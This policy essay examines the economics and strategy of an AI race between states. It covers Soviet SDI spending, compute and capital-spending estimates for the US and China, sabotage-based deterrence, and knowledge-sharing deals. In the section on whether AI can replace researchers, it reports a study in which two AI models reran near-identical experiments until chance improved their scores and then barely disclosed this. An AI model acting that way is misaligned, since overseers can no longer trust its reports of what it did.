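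These sums were for buying and operating weapons. The CIA had too little data to estimate total Soviet spending on missile defence research, but noted that research generally needs few workers, machines and raw materials compared with procurement. It had found no major new weapons programme begun in response to SDI. In 1984 the Soviet Union reportedly increased funding for "space defense" research fivefold while leaving its total science budget unchanged, so the extra money apparently came from other research.

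Soviet documents that became available later support this. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two very large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. Although the programmes looked like an attempt to match SDI, most of their projects were older ones that the defence industry had repackaged to secure funding. Few of the others got beyond paper studies, and the leadership did not commit to deploying anything.

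The most striking project, begun in 1976, was a space-based laser. In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched a test spacecraft that carried no working weapon. It failed to reach orbit, and work on the next one had stopped by September. By then the leadership preferred simple countermeasures, such as better decoys and weapons that could destroy American satellites. By Soviet estimates, one set of anti-satellite projects cost less than 1 per cent as much as the larger of the two 1985 programmes. That comparison exaggerates the saving, because the 1985 programme included nearly all Soviet space projects, but the countermeasures were clearly much cheaper.

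Podvig finds no evidence that SDI or the response to it added substantially to the Soviet military burden. Soviet officials did not seriously discuss moving resources to the civilian economy until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about SDI. The military budget as a whole created the burden that helped push Gorbachev to retreat from the arms race.

Podvig warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he judges the size of the programmes mainly by flight tests and deployed weapons. This method would reveal a huge building programme but could miss a drain on scarce talent. The CIA noted that advanced missile defence research needed little investment but could tie up vital scientific skills. It also had a report that the Soviet government was assigning top graduates from some technical schools to work against SDI. If those graduates would otherwise have helped modernise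 Soviet industry, the country lost more than the research budget shows. But neither account suggests that this loss made the competition unsustainable.

The Soviet Union had good reason to worry about SDI even though the research was affordable. Suppose a research race costs 5 billion rubles and has an even chance of leading to a deployment that costs 100 billion. The expected cost is 55 billion, of which 50 billion is for production. A government could want to end such a race long before the research became a burden. Stafford and colleagues' claim is only about research, so it does not rule out a technology race becoming unbearable because of the production leaders expect to follow.

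Most of the evidence also comes from very large economies. The Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five years. A country with an annual output of $100 billion would have had to spend more than 4 per cent of it each year to do the same work, and a shortage of physicists would probably have stopped it before the expense did. Latecomers usually pay less because they can copy. Pakistan, for example, built its bomb with the help of centrifuge designs taken from a European company. Research costs are therefore most likely to ruin a small state that has to develop a technology without help, especially if it cannot buy the technology or rely on an ally for protection.

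## Whether computing power lets states spend far more on an AI race

Earlier research programmes used only a small share of a country's output, partly because trained scientists were scarce. AI may be different because much of the research consists of running experiments on specialised chips, which factories can produce far faster than universities can train physicists. AI systems also do some of the research, and if they could replace scientists altogether, a government could in effect hire researchers by buying more chips. Stafford and colleagues doubted that a state could efficiently turn a large share of its resources into research progress, but AI is the most likely exception.

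### From money to capability

Money helps at every step of developing an AI model, but each step has a limit that money cannot quickly remove. A developer pays for chips and a data centre to house them, then uses the chips for a training run. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it improves by trial and error at tasks such as writing code.

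| Step | What money buys | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A larger share of the factories' output | A major factory upgrade takes about two years |
| Data centre | Buildings, cooling and power plants | Very large sites can take two to five years |
| Training run | More computing for each model | Trial runs have to come first |
| Capability | More experiments | Someone has to think of better methods |

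The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A government could immediately outbid other buyers for AI chips, but it could not quickly increase the total supply. The research group Epoch AI notes that AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that faster growth in chip production would need "dramatic economic changes". Until factories expand, much of the extra spending will raise chip prices or take chips from other users, just as extra research funding once raised physicists' pay.

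Large data centres can take months or years to build. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW), to take four or five years. xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus, in just over four months. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since Colossus opened in August 2024.

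More computing power does not guarantee a better model, because training methods matter too. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

### What a national AI project could buy

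In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated what the United States could achieve if it put the same share of economic output into AI as it once put into the Manhattan Project or NASA. The Manhattan Project's peak share would be $122 billion a year today, and NASA's during Apollo would be $244 billion. They concluded that such a project could train a model using about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, and 500 times as many as the largest training run before their estimate.

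They reached this figure in two ways. First, they estimated how much computing $244 billion a year would buy over three years. They assumed that 80 per cent of the money went on hardware, that chips became 30 per cent better value each year, and that the chips ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed. This gives 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. Second, they projected the sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and assumed that the project took over most of the chips in the country. That would give it the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) and about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations.

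The project would need 7.4 GW of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of over 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build. But the United States already had plans to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Berg and Ho estimated that the necessary power plants would cost only about $8 billion. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. They therefore expected the project to run short of chips before power.

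Private spending has since far exceeded the Apollo budget. The four largest American investors expect to spend about three times as much in 2026 as Berg and Ho's larger project would have spent in a year. But they compete with each other, and most AI computing probably does not go to developing the most advanced models. A government might therefore gain more by pooling existing chips than by adding money. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing and advance progress by about a year. The state could speed up the race sharply with little new spending, but whoever had been using the chips would lose access to them.

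### What the United States and China are spending

Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend a total of $720–740 billion for the year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Rhodium Group, in *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026), expects AI investment in China to double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026 and to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027.

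The table compares these sums with estimates of military spending from SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm. The shares of output are approximate and assume American output of $31 trillion in 2025 and $32 trillion in 2026, and Chinese output of 140 trillion yuan in 2025 and 145 trillion yuan in 2026.

| | AI investment, 2026 | Share of output | Military spending, 2025 | Share of output |
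|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $720–740 billion (four companies) | 2.3% | $954 billion | 3.1% |
| China | $139 billion | 0.6% | $336 billion | 1.7% |

The American figure leaves out other large investors, such as Oracle and SpaceX, but includes spending that has little to do with AI. About a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter was outside its cloud-computing business. The figure is therefore rough, but 2.3 per cent of output is nearly six times the Manhattan Project's peak share and slightly more than the share spent on all federal research in 1964.

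Much of this money pays for equipment that serves customers, so it isn't all research spending. The Manhattan Project also spent most of its money on factories and equipment, but its uranium factories could do little except make uranium. An AI company, however, can switch many of its chips from serving customers to running experiments almost at once.

The comparison may understate China's effort. Wallstreetcn's *AI大战* ("The AI War") reports Goldman Sachs's view that data centres cost much less to build in China and that the state leads much of the investment. The government plans to put 2 trillion yuan into computing networks between 2026 and 2030, or about 0.3 per cent of output a year. Some of this may overlap with Rhodium's figure. Goldman put China's data-centre capacity at 60 per cent of the American level in mid-2025. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure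 Boom*, counted individual sites and found just over 24 GW in China, against 56 GW in the United States by the end of 2026, or about 43 per cent. These figures cover data centres of all kinds, and many Chinese sites get less AI computing from the same power.

### The gap in chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on the roofs and work out how much power the buildings could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that the site had computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000.

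Horinger had roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which reduces Horinger's share to about 5.5 per cent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

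A comparison of two sites doesn't show how two countries compare, but the shortage of good chips affects all of China. AI chips need very fast memory, and American export controls limit China's access to it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But by 2028 Nvidia should also get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each unit of memory, so its total computing power would still be about a hundred times Huawei's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up.

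The United States could increase China's supply of AI computing power faster by allowing chip exports than China could by spending more. The American think tank CFR estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more AI computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

Money could still become the tighter limit. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, expects finance to matter more than chips in the long run, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has said it "simply can't afford to train the largest models". To match the four American companies, China would have to invest about 3.4 per cent of its output, twice what it spends on its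 armed forces. That would be a heavy burden, but China cannot usefully spend that much while good chips are scarce. Export controls therefore keep China behind and, perhaps unintentionally, also hold down what it spends on the race.

### Whether AI can replace scarce researchers

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

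AI's growing help with research could explain the change, but so could other factors. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. Some evidence supports this. Pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. That post also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though its author doubts this.

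Loss also captures only part of a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve for Anthropic and stressed that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Two broader indices of capability show no matching break in OpenAI's progress, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR note. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use longer answers.

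Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suspects that this was a one-off gain from training models to reason, and that OpenAI had got the same gain earlier. Many people credited AI coding agents, but OpenAI's models had made a similar jump in 2024, when such agents were much weaker.

Outsiders will find it hard to settle this. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A rival government would probably know even less about how efficiently the other side was turning money into progress.

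In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) directly tested whether AI models can invent new methods. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to devise a better way to train AI models. They then compared the results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain, or 15 per cent after accounting for slower training. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

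Both models also exaggerated their results by rerunning almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which their reports mentioned only in passing or not at all. A person would therefore have to check all their work, using up some of the scarce labour that AI is supposed to save. Newer models with prior knowledge of the technique still failed to match it fully, so the difficulty lay in carrying out the idea as well as in coming up with it.

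The experiment covered one technique and used a modest amount of computing power, and Owen and Bye emphasise how quickly models are improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude the same from METR's own tests. Models still fall short on ordinary work, however. Hong, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

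AI can speed up research a good deal without replacing researchers, but the remaining human work then limits how fast a project can go. The table shows how much faster a project would go if its tasks had to be done one after another and AI did some of them 10 or 100 times as fast as people.

| Share of the work that AI does | Overall speed if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed if AI is 100 times as fast |
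|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times |

Another tenfold increase in AI's speed hardly helps when AI does half the work, but it makes an enormous difference once AI does nearly all of it. A government would then have good reason to spend far more on chips, and it might reach that point quite suddenly. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.

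In the earlier calculation of research budgets, doubling the budget made progress 26 per cent faster, and a government stopped adding money when its spending reached about 34 per cent of what the progress was worth to it. If doubling the budget made progress 60 per cent faster, the government would stop at about 68 per cent. A government that valued progress at 5 per cent of output a year would then spend 3.4 per cent of output instead of 1.7 per cent.

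### When investment becomes a burden

Unlike arms, a data centre may earn back its cost. Amazon, for example, expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. SpaceX lets other AI companies, including Anthropic, use Colossus 2. If AI investment earns at least as much as the same resources would have earned elsewhere, competing has no net cost that the country could escape by ending the race.

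It is uncertain whether the investment will be profitable. The four American companies' combined free cash flow (the money left after investment) fell by 70 per cent in a year, to $62 billion, and three of them had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. They pay for equipment now and expect to earn from it later, so the fall does not mean that they are wasting money. According to Fitzgerald, Google's servers last about six years and its data centres between seven and forty.

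Returns look weaker in China. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) puts the revenue of Chinese AI models at $10.7 billion, less than 8 per cent of China's AI investment this year. OpenAI and Anthropic together report roughly ten times that revenue, about 15 per cent of what the four American companies are investing. Neither percentage is a rate of return, because the equipment will last for years and also supports other services. But an official publication of the Chinese Communist Party has warned against building data centres without enough demand.

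If the returns failed, private investors would lose a great deal of money and stop spending. The spending would become a lasting burden on the country only if the government kept it going because it feared its rival more than the losses.

Governments might also direct the investment from the start. In 2024 an American congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer a broader effort modelled on Apollo and involving the whole of society. State-directed investment is wasteful only where the state buys computing just because its rival is buying it too. A public data centre that helps doctors and engineers may be well worth its cost.

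A race could also crowd out civilian uses of computing power, and this cost might not appear in any budget. Suppose a country's data centres provide services worth 2 per cent of its output, and the government takes half of the centres for military research. The country loses services worth 1 per cent of output a year, even if the government pays the owners very little. It would lose more if the research also drew electricity away from factories.

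The earlier calculation of early deployment, which uses the same assumptions, shows the relative size of these losses. The relevant spending in that calculation is the part that the country does not get back.

| Yearly spending on the race (share of output) | Part the country recovers | Yearly loss (share of output) | Highest acceptable risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | All | None | 20% |
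| 2.3% | Half | 1.15% | About 21% |
| 2.3% | None | 2.3% | About 22% |
| 20% | Half | 10% | 30% |

At the current level of American spending, the cost of competing would barely affect the decision to deploy, even if every dollar were wasted. The cost would matter if a state spent a fifth of its economic output on the race, but it would be years before chip factories could supply an effort on that scale.

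A profitable race would lower the risk a state would accept. If competing earned the country 2 per cent of output a year more than other uses of the same resources, and those earnings stopped when the race ended, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 18 per cent. But a company that is running out of cash may release a risky system to bring in revenue, even if its country is gaining from the race.

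## What AI rivals can do besides racing on

An AI race could one day take a large share of a country's output. Even then, the government would not need to gamble on early deployment if it had a tolerable alternative. It could attack its rival's project, drop back and follow, or make an agreement. Stafford and colleagues' second condition holds only if the government finds all of these worse than the gamble.

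### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Whoever controlled such a system might dominate every other state, and losing control of it would put everyone in danger. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came close, and a government that expected this would have little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

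A state might start by secretly sabotaging a rival's training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI systems doing all the research on their successors.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such sabotage is possible today. The largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily. Most AI laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government could fix these weaknesses, but only by taking time and money from its research.

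Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Strictly speaking, the motive is preventive, because the rival is not about to attack.

### Whether the threat would work

Michael Mazarr, of the American think tank RAND, set out several objections with two colleagues and repeats them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related sites, and neither could destroy the other's without nuclear weapons. Neither could be sure how advanced the other's project was, and no obvious threshold separates a tolerable project from an intolerable one. A state might also race to finish before its rival could act. Both sides would then watch each other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and a mistake could start a war.

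The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a saboteur who wanted only to delay one large training run would not have to hit hundreds of sites. But the lost computing power is fairly easy to replace from other sites, so the delay might be short. Knowing when to act is a harder problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. A satellite can show how much cooling equipment a building has, but not whether its computers are serving customers or designing the next model.

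Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself, and that governments would spy on and threaten each other's projects with or without a doctrine. They want governments to discuss thresholds in advance and to escalate in steps. They argue that a recursion would leave time to respond, because most projections have it taking months or years rather than the days or weeks some fear. They add that vague threats can work, since no rival seems eager to test which cyberattack would provoke an American nuclear response.

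Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the fear would exist anyway, but Mazarr's comparison with the Cold War still weakens their case. Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because each side could absorb a first strike and then retaliate, so it could wait to check whether an alarm was real. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose the chance to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say correctly that their proposal doesn't depend on retaliation, but this is also why it would reward haste.

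The threat of sabotage may not deter a state from racing. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival wreck it. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, that the project costs 10 and that sabotage has a four-in-five chance of stopping it. Carrying on gives the state a one-in-five chance of gaining 100, which is worth 20 on average, or 10 after the cost of the project. Giving up is worth nothing, so the state carries on. If the project cost 25, carrying on would lose 5 on average and the state would stop. The threat of sabotage therefore works better when racing is expensive.

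The state could also spend another 10 on protecting its project. If that reduced the saboteur's chance of success to three in five, carrying on with the cheaper project would be worth 20 instead of 10. The threat of sabotage would then make the race more expensive without stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja count this expense as a benefit because it slows the aggressive state down. They also want states to agree not to harden their data centres in ways that would look like a drastic escalation.

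*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours mutual deterrence over a race because deterrence slows both sides. But it warns that better surveillance and computer security might one day make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impossible. Governments would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

### When a preventive attack would be likely

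Leaders would decide whether to attack based on what they believed about a rival's AI, even if they were wrong. Karl Mueller makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers. Even if AI could never make a disarming first strike possible, a government might attack because it feared its rival was about to gain the ability to launch one.

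Mueller describes three ways to make such an attack less likely. A state can protect, hide and spread out its facilities so that an attack would probably fail. It can threaten to retaliate, but the threat is less convincing if the attacker might stay hidden, as in a cyberattack or an assassination. Or it can make peace more attractive to its rival, for example by being open about its work or sharing technology.

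The contributors disagree about what makes the race most dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks it is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. He also warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, but a government in a close race has strong reasons to be secretive.

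Weak states may be the most tempted to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a poor AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Mazarr finds that neither of the two leading powers' governments seems to be thinking this way yet. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect gradual competition and do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

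No state is known to have attacked another's AI programme to stop it from reaching AGI, so these judgements draw on reasoning and on older rivalries. They indicate which conditions would make an attack more tempting, such as a sudden lead, poor information and a target that looks easy to destroy, but not how likely an attack is.

### Fear of decline and the cost of racing

Nearly all of this debate concerns fear of decline. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to attack because a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival, and this motive would be just as strong if racing cost nothing. A treaty that halved both sides' spending but let one of them finish first would not weaken the other's motive to attack.

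An attack meant to save money is harder to justify. Suppose an attack has an even chance of setting the rival back by a year, and that success would let the attacker halve its own spending for that year. The expected saving is a quarter of a year's spending. If the rival retaliated and destroyed equipment worth more than that, the attacker would have lost money. Companies on the attacking side would probably keep investing for commercial reasons, so the actual saving would be smaller.

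Cost could matter more if the standoff lasted. Like the containment of Iraq, MAIM would require each side to keep spying, keep its weapons ready and guard its own facilities year after year. Hendrycks and Khoja expect to need the arrangement only for some years, until states can move to a verifiable system. American officials also expected to contain Iraq only briefly. If sabotage became less effective and states never adopted a verifiable system, a government might eventually decide that an open attack would cost less than containing its rival indefinitely.

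Mazarr's proposal would also cost money. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to back the promise with good intelligence, continued investment and, above all, resilience. Resilience includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, which Hendrycks and Khoja fear could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Some of the spending would be worthwhile even without a rival, because better computer security and disaster planning also protect a country from criminals and accidents.

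### Following behind

A state can also stop trying to be first. It still needs some AI capability, but it can get much of that more cheaply by following the leader. If a laboratory has to try ten methods at a cost of 10 each to find one that works, it spends 100, while a follower that learns which method worked spends 10. Companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, make following cheaper still, because anyone with enough chips can run the finished model.

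Following works only if the leader's methods become known, the follower has enough computing power to use them, and the delay is bearable. The follower doesn't fully control any of these conditions. A leader that wanted to keep its advantage could stop publishing and restrict chip sales. If it let others use its models over the internet, it could still cut them off in a crisis. A follower would therefore want a few months' or years' notice of any danger, and enough independence to protect itself in the meantime.

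Rivals could spend the money they save on other sources of strength. In a paper on resilience, RAND argues that in some plausible futures, firms or nations that lose the sprint to advanced AI could later overtake the winner because they are better at withstanding AI accidents and attacks. This advantage would matter most if failures spread easily through power grids, supply chains or labour markets. A country that came second might then be better off than the winner if it kept its hospitals and banks working and the winner did not.

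China may already be pursuing a version of this strategy. According to Mazarr, Chinese experts consider the spread and use of AI as important as having the most capable model, and they expect open models to win influence abroad even if those models are less powerful. This is still competition, though in a different area, and a lack of good chips may force a country into it.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should put avoiding a disaster ahead of winning the race, though they do not want it to slow down or withdraw. It would do this by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and by preparing defences against new AI-enabled weapons. If these defences worked, losing the race would be less frightening, so the strategy could make withdrawal tolerable later.

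### The belief that the winner takes everything

Withdrawal looks intolerable to anyone who thinks that the first state to reach superintelligence will rule the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja give the usual argument that a state whose AI could do all the work of AI research might multiply its research effort overnight and turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close. It could then design new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps even undermine nuclear deterrence. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

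The earlier calculation about early deployment shows how much this belief matters. Suppose losing the race would be 90 per cent as bad as a disaster if the winner takes everything, but only 10 per cent as bad otherwise. As before, the race has a one-in-ten chance of ending each period, and competing costs 0.01 per period, where 1 is the harm done by a disaster.

| Believed chance that the winner takes everything | Expected loss from quitting | Expected loss from racing on | Better choice |
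|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.19 | Quit |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 | Race on |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.51 | Race on |

At a 10 per cent chance, even this cost of competing makes the state quit. At 50 per cent, the cost would have to rise above 0.025 per period, and at 90 per cent above 0.041. As the belief gets stronger, the highest acceptable risk of disaster from early deployment (the smaller of the two losses) also rises, from 18 to 51 per cent.

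Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain such an advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would break this pattern. Today's gap doesn't show who is right, because both countries still rely on human researchers and the disagreement is about what happens when one of them no longer does.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and much sooner in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant system would have to wait for people to run experiments, build factories and test products. These delays would give a rival time to catch up in at least some fields. But he concedes that a single dramatic threshold would change his conclusion. Such a threshold would most likely come from very fast progress in AI research itself.

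In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon makes what may be the strongest case against the belief that AGI would let a state safely attack a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons. He argues that the attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of the weapons at once, or stop nearly all of them in flight, with a system it could never test under real conditions. Its rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its command systems off the internet or find other ways to deliver a bomb. If even a few weapons got through, the attacker would lose cities.

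If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state could lose the race and still be safe from conquest, as the Soviet Union was when it gave up Eastern Europe. The losing state could still become poorer and less influential than the winner. A state without nuclear weapons would not be assured of the same safety unless an ally protected it. Fearon is more worried about AI that helps small groups build weapons of mass destruction or turn citizens against each other. Quitting the race would not protect a country from either threat.

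Fearon's argument can reduce the pressure to race only if leaders believe it. A government may be able to accept second place in AI if it trusts its nuclear weapons, but perhaps not if it even suspects they will soon be useless. Spending on harder-to-find submarines or more reliable command systems could therefore do as much as spending on AI to make leaving the race tolerable.

### Sharing knowledge with a laggard

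A leader might also persuade its rival to leave the race by offering something in return. The preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard gives up research on the most dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

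In each period of the model, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may cause an accident that harms both states. Every discovery brings an immediate benefit. One discovery will be transformative AI, which ends the race, but neither state knows in advance which one. The first state to reach it gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one that it has already tested, so the gap stays the same. The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one is trying new things. If either breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

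Whether the two states accept the deal depends on how many discoveries separate them. In the paper's main example, research costs 1 per period, each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, and losing the race costs 4 per period. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win that it stops sharing. Both prefer the deal only when the gap is two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

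Lower stakes can prevent a deal. If the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4 and everything else stays the same, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would refuse it at every gap because it has less to fear from a race. When the everyday benefits of research are small, however, a large gap prevents a race, since a laggard far behind has no reason to continue. When those benefits are very large, the states race at any gap.

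A simple payment from the leader to the laggard would often fail. The laggard would fall further behind while paid to wait, and at some point the leader could stop paying without fear of a race. A laggard that foresaw this would resume racing while it still could, so the leader would not agree to pay. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat.

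The deal can survive some secrecy. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, but an accident would reveal the research, and the laggard cannot openly use what it discovers. It may still keep to the deal if transformative AI is probably a long way off or if accidents are likely or severe. In another extension, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader promises to share one discovery at regular intervals. This sometimes works too, but an unlucky leader with nothing left to share would appear to be cheating, and the deal would collapse.

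A higher cost of research makes the laggard more willing to accept a deal, because accepting saves it the whole cost. The leader pays for research either way, and its reason to share is the threat that the laggard will race. In the example, a laggard that has fallen far behind can expect about 3.4 in future benefits from each period of research, for which it pays 1, plus 0.25 for the accidents it causes itself, so it keeps racing. If research cost more than about 3.2, the laggard would drop out without a deal, and the leader would have no need to share anything. Rising cost can therefore help a deal with a close rival but remove the leader's reason to make one with a distant rival.

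Stafford and Trager's main historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. States without these weapons refused to accept a ban unless they got something in return, and the final text of 1968 guaranteed them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Security guarantees from allies also contributed to this restraint, and the historian Dane Swango doubts that the treaty was meant as a trade. Some evidence suggests that civilian nuclear help makes a state more likely to seek a bomb, although joining the treaty makes it less likely.

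AI is a harder case than nuclear technology. A power station is easy to tell from a warhead, and inspectors can count the fuel that goes into it. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military systems are often identical and inspectors would need deep access to a country's economic and military secrets. In the model, too, the discoveries the leader shares are earlier steps towards the same dangerous technology, so a leader that feared secret research would hesitate to share them.

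Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable by agreeing on watermarks, special hardware or safety rules. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to large markets. Such a cartel would need much less intrusive inspection than a limit on AI itself, but it would leave the race and its expense largely unchanged.

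### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at several meetings in 2026. The two sides signed nothing on AI after the first, in Beijing in May (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but some experts thought such working-level contacts could keep problems from escalating.

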